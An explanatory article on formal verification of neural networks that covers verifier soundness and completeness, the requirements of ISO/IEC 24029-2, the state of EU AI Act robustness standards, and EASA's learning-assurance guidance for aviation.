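# Formal verification of neural networks: what standards ask and what tools can prove

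## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Engineers have long applied it to conventional software and hardware, but most work on verifying neural networks dates from the past decade. ISO and IEC, which write international standards together, published a methodology for it in 2023 as ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Standards for aircraft and cars now mention it too. Researchers and standards writers both use ordinary words such as "property", "sound" and "shall" in narrow senses, and much of what follows depends on those senses.

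### A network as a fixed function

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then stop changing, so the trained network is a fixed function f that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel, computes one score per label, and outputs the label with the highest score. If the developer retrains the network, f changes and any earlier proof about it no longer applies.

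The function is a chain of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write layer i as

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here zᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers coming out of the previous layer (for the first layer, the input x itself), Wᵢ is a table of weights, bᵢ is a list of constants, and σ is an activation function. Verification research has mostly dealt with one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

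ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. This kink at zero makes verification difficult. Without it, the network's layers would combine into a single linear formula that is easy to analyse. With n ReLUs, each either on or off, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, each with its own linear formula.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential paper on verifying ReLU networks, uses a toy network with one input, two hidden units and one output. One hidden unit computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first minus the second. For x = 3 the output is 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3 = −3. The network always returns its input. A person can check this by hand, but not for a network with several hundred units, so researchers write programs to do it.

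### Properties

Such a program is a verifier. It takes a network and a property, and tries to prove the property or to find an input that breaks it. A property has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi, has a miniature example that happens to fit the toy network, since it concerns the function f(x) = x. Let X be the numbers within 0.1 of 1, and let Y be the numbers that are at least 1. The property is false: 0.99 lies in X, and the output is 0.99. Lower the bar in Y to 0.9 and the property is true. Neither version has any bearing on x = 2. Whoever chooses X and Y settles how much a proof will be worth, and a verifier has no way to check that choice.

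According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the property that researchers study most is local robustness. It addresses a well-known weakness of image classifiers, which can switch to a wrong label after a change to the image too slight for a person to care about. Take one image x₀ whose correct label is c. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

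‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j other than c

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel, ε is the perturbation radius, and f_c(x) is the score for label c. In the general form above, X is a small box of images around x₀, and Y is the set of score lists in which c has the highest score. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, a value that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used on networks for handwritten digits. A pixel at 0.50 may then take any value from 0.48 to 0.52, and all the pixels may change at once. A neighbourhood can also be defined by other kinds of change. In an ISO/IEC example, the property covers every image produced by rotating a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees.

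A global property needs no sample image and covers the whole range of inputs for which the network is meant to work. For example, a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions might have the speeds and courses of the aircraft and of an intruder among its inputs. One global property is that the network advises a turn whenever an intruder is near and closing on a collision course. An engineer can put numbers on "near" and "closing" because each input is a physical quantity. This is much harder with a camera image, because no single pixel means anything by itself and nobody has a formula for the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. Local properties are easier to specify, which is roughly the reason ISO/IEC give for their greater popularity.

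A verifier also needs the property written in a file, in a language with one fixed meaning. The field has had a common format, VNN-LIB, since 2020. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 never formally defined its grammar or the mathematical problem that a given file stands for, and that tool developers ended up with incompatible variants. Their new version defines both the grammar and the problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual contest has begun moving to it.

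### Proof, counterexample or neither

A verifier's run can end in a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or an inconclusive result. The first two occurred with the toy network, where "at least 0.9" can be proved and 0.99 is a counterexample to "at least 1". For the third, suppose a verifier saves computation by establishing only that the outputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the outputs are at least 0.9, and they provide no counterexample, so the result is inconclusive even though the property is true. A run that times out is also inconclusive.

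The scoring at VNN-COMP gives an idea of how the field values these outcomes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a team needs fifteen right answers to make up for one wrong one.

Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the input in question. A claim of proof covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network on any one of them can't confirm it. The organisers of VNN-COMP usually do not know the correct answer in advance, so when two verifiers disagree, they require the one that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which they run themselves.

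A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property of the kind it handles.

A verifier can have either soundness or completeness without the other. A program that always prints "inconclusive" is sound, because it never reports a proof, but it is useless. A program that always prints "proved" is complete by the definition in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), under which a complete verifier predicts every true property to be true. But it is unsound, and would pass even a network that misbehaves on every input. For safety purposes, that is far worse than the first program, which doesn't mislead anyone.

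Definitions of soundness and completeness vary. Liu and colleagues treat a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats a bogus counterexample as a failure of soundness. The difference matters little as long as the verifier returns the input that supposedly causes the violation, because rerunning the network on it exposes the error.

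A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If a complete verifier is stopped after an hour, its result can therefore be inconclusive, as an incomplete verifier's can. Incomplete verifiers give up the guarantee of an answer from the start in return for speed.

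### What testing leaves open

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks each output. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in either direction, a pixel that starts at least two steps from either end of the scale has five possible values. When every pixel does, there are 5⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is far too many to test.

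If a thousand images drawn at random from the neighbourhood all get the right label, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the classifier mislabels less than about 0.3 percent of the neighbourhood. That may be good enough against random noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who will search for a mislabelled image instead of drawing at random. A proof of local robustness shows that no such image exists within ε.

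Testing can still measure performance that nobody knows how to write as a pair of sets X and Y, and so cannot be proved, such as how well a classifier recognises pedestrians in heavy rain. A tester can measure this by running the finished program on realistic data. ISO/IEC therefore present formal methods as a complement to other methods.

### What a standard can ask for

A standard is a document that sets out the terms, methods or minimum requirements a committee has agreed on. Following it is voluntary unless a law refers to it or two companies write it into a contract.

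The verb in each sentence of a standard determines how binding that sentence is. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, explain that "shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" gives permission. ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses all three. Under its clause on stability (how far the output stays the same when the input changes), a stability criterion "shall" define at least the inputs and outputs that it covers, and a developer "may" use such a criterion to compare models. Elsewhere, training data "should" be representative of the data expected in use. Even a "shall" binds only developers who claim to follow the standard or are required to by law or contract. But Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that recommendations can also have consequences, because a judge or business partner may conclude that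 a company knew of a recommendation and ought to have followed it.

A standard can therefore discuss formal verification at length without requiring anyone to do it, so readers have to check whether its verbs express requirements or only recommendations.

Regulators also distinguish a requirement, which is what has to be true of a product, from a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product or organisation meets the requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its system on this distinction, as it describes in *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*. The European Parliament and the Council adopt a regulation, and the European Commission adopts implementing rules under it. Both are binding. EASA's own acceptable means of compliance are not binding, but an applicant who follows them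 is presumed to comply with the law, and the authorities have to recognise that compliance. Anyone may propose an alternative, but they lose this presumption, and EASA expects evidence that the alternative meets the intent of the rule.

A regulator could require that a collision-avoidance network always advise a turn when an intruder is near and closing, and accept formal verification as one way of showing it, alongside simulation and flight tests. Or the regulator could require the proof itself. The difference matters in practice when a verifier returns "inconclusive", because the developer can fall back on other evidence only if the regulator accepts it.

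In either case the certifier will want evidence that somebody other than the applicant can check, because the applicant built the network, probably ran the verifier too, and has a financial interest in the outcome. An outsider can repeat a test or rerun a counterexample, but a result that just says "proved" gives them very little to examine. One remedy is tool qualification, which means showing that the verifier is reliable enough to replace a check otherwise done by people or tests. Another is a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check step by step. Roy and colleagues note that the missing definitions in VNN-LIB 1.0 held back work on such certificates, since a record of a proof is of limited use while the exact statement being proved is open to interpretation.

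### Where demand and delivery can part

A committee can easily ask for a proof, but whether a developer can supply it depends first on the network's size. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLUs each, and many commercial networks are orders of magnitude larger, which raises the question of how large a network the tools can handle. If a verifier settles most of the properties on a list and times out on the rest, it is also unclear what the developer has shown. Coverage is limited too, because a local robustness proof applies only to inputs close to one image, and a camera in service will record images that nobody had during certification.

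The remaining two questions concern the proof itself. The first is whether it still holds for the program that runs. Verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but the computer in the aircraft or car rounds after every operation. The second is how much a certifier should rely on the verifier, which is software with its own bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes cases where one verifier reports a proof and no other can find a counterexample, which leaves no easy way to test whether the first was right.

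## What does the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 ask for?

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a methodology for developers to assess the robustness of neural networks using formal methods. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, prepared it with JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It has 23 pages and costs 135 Swiss francs. A free sample covers clauses 1 to 5, which define the robustness properties, and the start of clause 6, on methods. Only the headings are public for the rest of clause 6 and for clause 7, on the life cycle.

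The public clauses of ISO/IEC 24029-2 require developers to state exactly what they are checking, but do not require anyone to run a verifier or obtain a proof.

### Model, requirement, method

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes the classical use of formal methods in three steps. First, the developer defines the system in a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours". Second, the developer writes the requirement mathematically. In the standard's example, a network labels an image "car", and the question is whether the label changes if an arbitrary pixel changes. For a given network and image, the answer is either yes or no. Third, a formal method yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

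Rounding complicates the first step. A trained network is already a mathematical function, but the processor that runs it rounds the results of its calculations, so the output can differ from the function's exact value. The public clauses of the standard contain no rule about arithmetic.

### The domain

The set of inputs X from the previous section corresponds to what ISO/IEC call the domain, which is the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, for example, these attributes can include that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70 percent of it is visible. The system's performance falls off once the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

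That list describes the domain well enough for a person to check a photograph against it, but a verifier can't use it because it is not a formula over pixel values.

The definition of a *bounded* domain is also a little odd. ISO/IEC call a domain bounded if it contains finitely many objects. Colour images with n pixels and 8 bits per colour channel form a bounded domain, since there are at most 256³ⁿ of them, but English sentences do not. By this definition, though, the speeds between 100 and 200 knots form an unbounded domain, because the range contains infinitely many real numbers. This matters little, since ISO/IEC only require the *objects* to be bounded, meaning that a finite number of attributes can represent each one.

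### Four kinds of property

A *stability* property concerns how much the output changes as the input varies over a domain. Local robustness is the familiar example. ISO/IEC allow the question to be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For local robustness, the open question means finding the largest ε for which robustness can be proved. ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for any network that makes decisions, such as a classifier, but advise against them for chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

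Stability alone does not show that a network performs well, since a classifier that labels every image "car" is perfectly stable. ISO/IEC 24029-2 addresses this by noting that a stability criterion depends on prior knowledge of the expected output, which the developer either already has or gets from another source, such as a simulation.

A *sensitivity* property concerns how much the output varies, and ISO/IEC consider it especially suitable for networks that estimate a quantity. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle. A developer could require that

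|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every x in X

where x₀ is a chosen input, X is a set of inputs around it, and δ is the threshold, say half a metre. The estimate may then move by up to half a metre as the input varies over X, but no further.

*Relevance* is about the reasons for an output. The developer ranks the inputs by their influence on the output and checks whether the ranking meets a stated requirement. For a network that identifies vehicles, the requirement might be that the most relevant pixels lie on the wheels. ISO/IEC recommend this kind of property for tasks that a human can also do. They accept that experts may disagree, since two networks with very different rankings can both be acceptable. They suggest that the experts could settle the disagreement by a vote. Formal methods can compute the influence of each input, but a vote on whether the ranking is acceptable isn't a proof in the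 sense of the previous section.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 also covers *reachability*, which concerns a sequence of actions rather than a single output. The network controls an agent, and the question is whether the agent can ever enter a given set of states, such as those in which two aircraft collide. Answering it also requires a model of the environment that describes how each action affects the next state. The answer is yes or no if the environment behaves deterministically, and a probability if it behaves randomly. Reachability comes closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the result is only as reliable as the environment model.

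Two of the published definitions appear to contain editing errors. A note in one says that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative. In the 2022 draft, sensitivity meant responding to informative changes, which is the version that makes sense. The other defines "model checking", a long-established verification technique, as "formal expression of a theory", which was the draft's definition of "model" as used in model checking. These errors are unlikely to mislead a specialist, but an auditor might well take the definitions at face value.

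### What each "shall" obliges

The public clauses contain only a few "shall" sentences addressed to developers, and most apply only to a developer who has already chosen to do something.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | When specifying a domain | Determine it by a set of clearly defined attributes |
| 5.3.1 | To prove that a network keeps performing on noisy inputs | Express a stability property |
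| 5.3.2 | When using a stability criterion | Define at least the input space, the output space and the stability property expected |
| 5.4.1 | When using sensitivity analysis to find out whether a network stays bounded | Carry out the analysis over a domain |
| 5.4.2 | When using a sensitivity criterion | Define at least the domain and the thresholds to check |
| 5.3.2, 5.4.2, 5.5.2 | When comparing networks by stability, sensitivity or relevance | Use the same task, the same domain and the same objective |

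The requirement in 5.3.1 comes closest to demanding a proof, but it applies only to developers who want one. Developers who are content with statistical testing don't have to express a stability property. On the checking itself, ISO/IEC say only that a developer "can" check a stability criterion with formal methods.

The clause on reachability also uses "shall", but only to describe the content of a property: failure states that the agent "shall avoid" and goal states that it "shall reach". It tells the developer only that the agent's network "should" satisfy the criterion for a given set of initial states.

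The committee tightened some of the wording between draft and publication. In the 2022 draft, a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes to be of practical use, and the committee changed this to "shall". It also changed the conditions for comparing two networks by their stability to "shall". But it loosened the sentence on sensitivity. The draft could be read as requiring anyone who wanted to prove that a network stays bounded to use sensitivity analysis. The final text leaves the choice of method open and only regulates how a developer carries out sensitivity analysis.

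### Methods and life cycle

Clause 6 has headings for several families of methods. A solver treats the network and the property as a set of constraints and searches for an input that breaks the property. Abstract interpretation passes a whole set of inputs through the network, using simpler sets that enclose the true ones. Model checking explores the states a system can enter. Reachability analysis has separate headings for deterministic and non-deterministic environments.

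The public part of the clause deals with four architectures. For piecewise linear networks, which include ReLU networks, ISO/IEC mention solvers and several other techniques. They add that most current networks are piecewise linear. That is doubtful now that so much of AI uses transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their self-attention layers are not piecewise linear. Researchers can write a binarized network, in which all activations are binary, as an exact Boolean formula and give it to a solver.

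Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and keep an internal state. One technique in the standard trains a "shadow model", a simpler finite-state machine that approximates the network, and checks that instead. This fits poorly with the first of the three steps, which requires a model that captures all possible behaviours precisely. A proof about the shadow model applies to the network only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. The standard also cites work that avoids this problem by applying abstract interpretation directly to recurrent networks.

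For transformers, ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes a method that splits each layer into sub-layers and handles three kinds of operation separately: linear transformations, nonlinear functions of a single number, and the operations inside self-attention. According to the standard, self-attention is the hardest part to verify.

Clause 7 is organized by the stages of a network's life cycle. The headings for design and development are "Identifying the recognized features" and "Checking separability", and those for verification and validation are "Covering parts of the input domain" and "Measuring perturbation impact". Deployment also has a heading, and the last headings, for operation and monitoring, concern robustness on a domain of operation and changes in robustness. Judging by these headings, the standard treats verification as something to repeat after release. This is sensible because developers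 may retrain the network, and its inputs may drift from those they expected.

### Two strains in the text

ISO/IEC 24029-2 concedes in its introduction that formal methods "can have issues in terms of scalability", and adds in the same sentence that they still apply to all types of neural network. Both statements can be true if "apply" means only that somebody has published a technique for that type of network. In that sense, a verifier applies to a large transformer even if it runs for a week and returns "inconclusive". The public clauses give no network size up to which a developer can expect an answer, so the claim that formal methods apply to every type of network is little help in planning.

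The standard's coverage requirement is also in tension with common practice. Under clause 5.3.2, a stability criterion has to cover a whole domain, so checking "a specific set of examples" or only the training or validation data is not enough. According to clause 5.1, people more commonly verify local properties, and a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset.

A developer could reconcile the two by declaring the small box around each test image to be a separate domain with its own criterion. Each proof then covers every input in its domain, as clause 5.3.2 demands. This seems to comply with the wording of the standard, but the boxes together cover only the test images and slight variations of them. That fits poorly with the definition of a domain as the set of possible inputs to the network, and with the recommendation that the specified domain be sufficient for the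 system to do its job.

The stricter reading, in which the criterion has to cover the whole domain of use, fits the definitions better. It is workable for a collision-avoidance network with a few physical inputs. It is close to unusable for a camera because individual pixels have no meaning, as ISO/IEC acknowledge. The stricter reading therefore excludes many of the networks people most want to verify. Developers can satisfy the looser reading, but it permits very small claims. How small depends on how much of the domain a set of local proofs can cover, which a later section discusses.

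### What the developer decides alone

The public clauses set no numerical requirements. A sensitivity criterion must define its thresholds, but the developer chooses them, along with ε and the number of test images. The clauses don't limit the share of inconclusive results or require the verifier to be sound. The headings in the unpublished part don't mention soundness, arithmetic or inconclusive results, though the text under them may.

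Suppose a developer chooses ten test images, sets ε to a single brightness step, and gets two proofs and eight timeouts. This work meets every "shall" in the table if the developer has defined the domain by clear attributes and stated the input set, the output set and the property. A competitor who does the same but proves robustness around ten thousand images at ten times the radius also meets them all. Both can say they followed the standard, and a customer has to read the two specifications to see the difference.

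Leaving the choice of ε to developers is defensible, because the same standard has to serve medical imaging, speech processing and predictive maintenance, and no single value would suit them all. Committees for particular industries are better placed to set thresholds, and requiring developers to record their choices gives those committees something to regulate. But soundness and arithmetic matter in every industry, because a false proof is worthless in all of them. The standard could at least have required developers to report which verifier they used and what it assumes about rounding. It leaves the question of whether a certifier should trust a verifier to tool qualification, which other standards address.

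A new edition does not seem to be in preparation. In July 2026, the ISO/IEC catalogue page showed the first edition as current and showed no revision. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from the same month, lists the 24029 series among SC 42's published standards but includes no revision of it among the major projects.

### Its weight in European law

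The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components of products. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on robustness written with a European committee, but following it does not count as a way of complying with the Act.

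The Act gives that status only to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. EASA's acceptable means of compliance work in much the same way for aviation. A developer who follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 instead can offer the results as evidence, but the authorities need not presume that the system meets the requirements.

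While ISO/IEC 24029-2 was still a draft, BSI invited comments, in *Information technology*, on a proposal to adopt it as a European standard. The stated aim was to help build a trustworthiness framework for AI. The project reached a preliminary review that closed in January 2023, and the catalogue entry, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, still listed it at that stage in December 2024. By contrast, Part 1 of the series, an overview of robustness methods that sets no requirements, became a European technical report in December 2023, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Luxembourg data sheet of July 2026 lists no European version of Part 2 among JTC 21's major standards, published or planned. This is weak evidence, because the sheet is selective and also omits the European version of Part 1.

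JTC 21 chose to write its own standards on risk management and trustworthiness rather than develop them jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The trustworthiness framework is the relevant one here because StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* identifies it as the response to the Commission's requests for standards on robustness and accuracy.

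That work is late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026, the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

Plans for the robustness standard have been particularly unsettled. In May 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the framework, EN 18229, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, and the Luxembourg sheet listed no part on robustness. On 4 August 2026, accuracy became Part 4 and a separate project began for Part 5, "Robustness", which DIN lists without a publication date. It is too early to know whether Part 5 will mention formal verification,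 refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2, or ask only for tests.

The standard for cybersecurity, the third subject of Article 15, is further along. Its draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model fail. Local robustness proofs address that threat, so the cybersecurity standard could bring a requirement for them into European law before the robustness standard exists.

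In May 2026, the Council and the Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in part because the standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that other EU laws already regulate. The first date is just under 16 months after the start of work on Part 5. If JTC 21 misses the first date, developers will have to meet Article 15 without a harmonised standard on robustness and argue case by case that their evidence is adequate.

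Outsiders may find it hard to follow the drafting in the meantime. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these texts (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

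## What do aviation rules ask for?

No aviation rule in force in Europe or the United States yet requires anyone to prove a property of a neural network. EASA has issued guidance and one formal proposal, an international committee has a draft standard, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with one company on how to approve one small network. EASA is writing its own rules to cover the AI Act's requirements for aircraft and air traffic systems, so aviation depends less than other industries on JTC 21's missing robustness standard.

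### Why the software rules fit badly

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), which the US standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Regulators accept it as a means of compliance and few applicants try anything else, though it isn't law. Developers write down what the software has to do, refine those requirements until a programmer can code from them, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They then test against the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

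Traceability and coverage reveal little about a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that humans cannot interpret individual weights, which limits how far anyone can trace them to requirements. Coverage is even less informative, because every unit takes part in every calculation and a single test case can therefore achieve 100 percent.

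The toy network from the first section shows that code can reach that 100 percent and still be wrong. Suppose training gets one sign wrong, so that the network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) instead of max(0, x) − max(0, −x). A test with x = 3 runs every line of code and correctly returns 3. If the programmer wrote the ReLU as an if-statement, the test also covers both branches, because each of the two hidden units takes a different one. Yet for x = −3 the network returns 3 instead of −3.

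DO-178C still works for the program around the weights, which is ordinary code, but it has no way to show that the weights themselves are right.

### Assurance levels

The amount of evidence DO-178C requires depends on the design assurance level (DAL). Engineers assign this level based on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
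| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and decision, plus evidence that each condition in a decision matters by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | None |
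| E | No effect on safety | None |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which the machine learning part contains nothing at level A or B. It also requires a network to meet the full rigour of the level that engineers assign to it, even if the network is a small part of a larger system.

This cap weakens the case for demanding proofs, because proofs are most useful where one wrong output can destroy an aircraft, and EASA has excluded those functions for now. The cap would probably exclude the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, since a wrong advisory can contribute to a mid-air collision.

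EASA also sorts applications by how much control a human keeps. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, a person and AI work as a team, and the system can decide or act under human oversight. At Level 3, the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The two scales are separate because a system that only gives advice can still cause serious harm if the advice is wrong and a pilot follows it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA argues that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

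### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing requirements to code. The developer plans and documents the whole learning process so that a certifier can be adequately confident that the developer has found and corrected the errors in it. The resulting component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust enough. EASA set out the details in a concept paper (Issue 2, March 2024).

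Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to code, and the right arm runs back up from small tests to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report from a joint project with a company that worked on visual landing guidance, names the steps:

1. *System requirements and design.* Engineers decide what the whole system has to do.
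2. *Requirements for the machine learning component.* They pass some of the requirements down to the component. This is also the point to fix its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it has to work.
3. *Data management.* The developer collects, labels and prepares separate data sets for training, validation and testing, and checks them for errors and gaps.
4. *Learning process management.* Before training, the developer settles matters such as the architecture and the performance measures. The training hardware and software libraries also need identifying, and qualifying if the applicant wants credit for them.
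5. *Model training.*
6. *Learning process verification.* The developer checks the trained model's performance on independent data, along with its stability and robustness.
7. *Model implementation.* Programmers turn the trained model into the program that will run on board. EASA expects them to document every transformation and show that none degrades the model's behaviour.
8. *Inference model verification and integration.* The developer verifies that program and builds it into the system.
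9. *Independent data and learning verification.* A further check, independent of the people who did the work, goes back over the data and the training.
10. *Requirements verification.* The developer tests the component against the requirements from step 2, then the system against those from step 1.

Formal verification could contribute at several points. EASA commissioned a two-year research project on means of compliance from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells verification software. The project's May 2024 summary, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), places the checks of robustness and stability at steps 6, 8 and 9. A proof at step 6 concerns the trained model, but step 7 may then change that model, a problem discussed in a later section.

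### Generalisation, stability and robustness

EASA's objectives carry short codes, and the one on generalisation is LM-04. It calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", in the words of Bezzecchi and colleagues. Such a bound limits how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on the data it has already seen. The simplest kind uses N test examples that played no part in training. If they come independently from the same source as the inputs in service, then with probability at least 1 − δ

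true error rate ≤ error rate on the test set + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. A network that gets 1 percent of the test examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 2.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

This is a statement about averages, so it doesn't identify which inputs fail, and it no longer holds if conditions in service differ from those in the test data. A local robustness proof, by contrast, covers every input in one small box but gives no error rate for inputs outside it. Formal verification alone can't meet LM-04, although Bezzecchi and colleagues list robustness guarantees among the analyses that can support a bound. Some bounds in the research literature can also mislead. Galibert and colleagues warn that certain measures computed from the size of the weights correlate negatively with how well networks generalise.

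The objectives on stability and robustness are closer to what a verifier does. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the model is stable and robust across the entire ODD, including edge cases (a condition at its extreme, such as very low sun) and corner cases (several extremes together). EASA's notion of robustness also covers outliers, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial examples. Galibert and colleagues note that ISO/IEC can mean something different by the term.

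Objective LM-16 concerns whether the verification is complete. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) interprets it, together with the data objective DM-08, as requiring evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. EASA suggests quantitative approaches, such as dividing the parameter space into hypercubes (boxes in many dimensions) and assessing data density and model stability in each.

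This plan is workable for a few physical inputs, and it suits verifiers, which already take boxes as input. If a network has five inputs and the developer cuts each range into 20 parts, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million boxes to check, which takes a lot of computing but can be finished. For a greyscale image with only 784 pixels, just cutting each pixel's range in half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check.

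A developer of a camera system could instead divide conditions such as distance, viewing angle and light into a manageable number of boxes. But a verifier would need a formula for the images in each box, which nobody has, so the developer would still have to test the system on sample images.

### Where formal methods come in

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy these objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness over the whole input space. That would make formal verification close to compulsory. The argument is valid if "robust across the entire ODD" means robust for every input. If it means that the developer has examined every region of the ODD and found no problem, careful testing could be enough. EASA's recent wording is closer to the second reading. The paper for the September 2026 conference lists "robustness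 testing" among the evidence for AI assurance and does not mention formal methods.

In the concept paper, EASA separates objectives from "anticipated" means of compliance. Formal methods fall under means of compliance, but only provisionally. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that these methods "are being explored as acceptable means of compliance", alongside automated generation of test data and runtime monitors, which track a network's behaviour in operation. EASA has encouraged this exploration. Its *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour against objectives in Issue 2.

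An applicant may therefore offer a proof, or other evidence if the verifier times out, but cannot be sure what will be enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods to use for the objectives.

EASA writes in the foreword to Issue 2 of the concept paper that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", though some researchers describe it as if it were law. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, for instance, uses the word "mandate". The concept paper can still affect a real project, because EASA may refer to its objectives in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles an open question for one certification project, or build a Special Condition on them. Bezzecchi and colleagues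 report that EASA has already done this for several manufacturers, and they expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

### The proposed European rules

EASA took the first step from guidance to rules on 10 November 2025, when it published a consultation draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or work with them.

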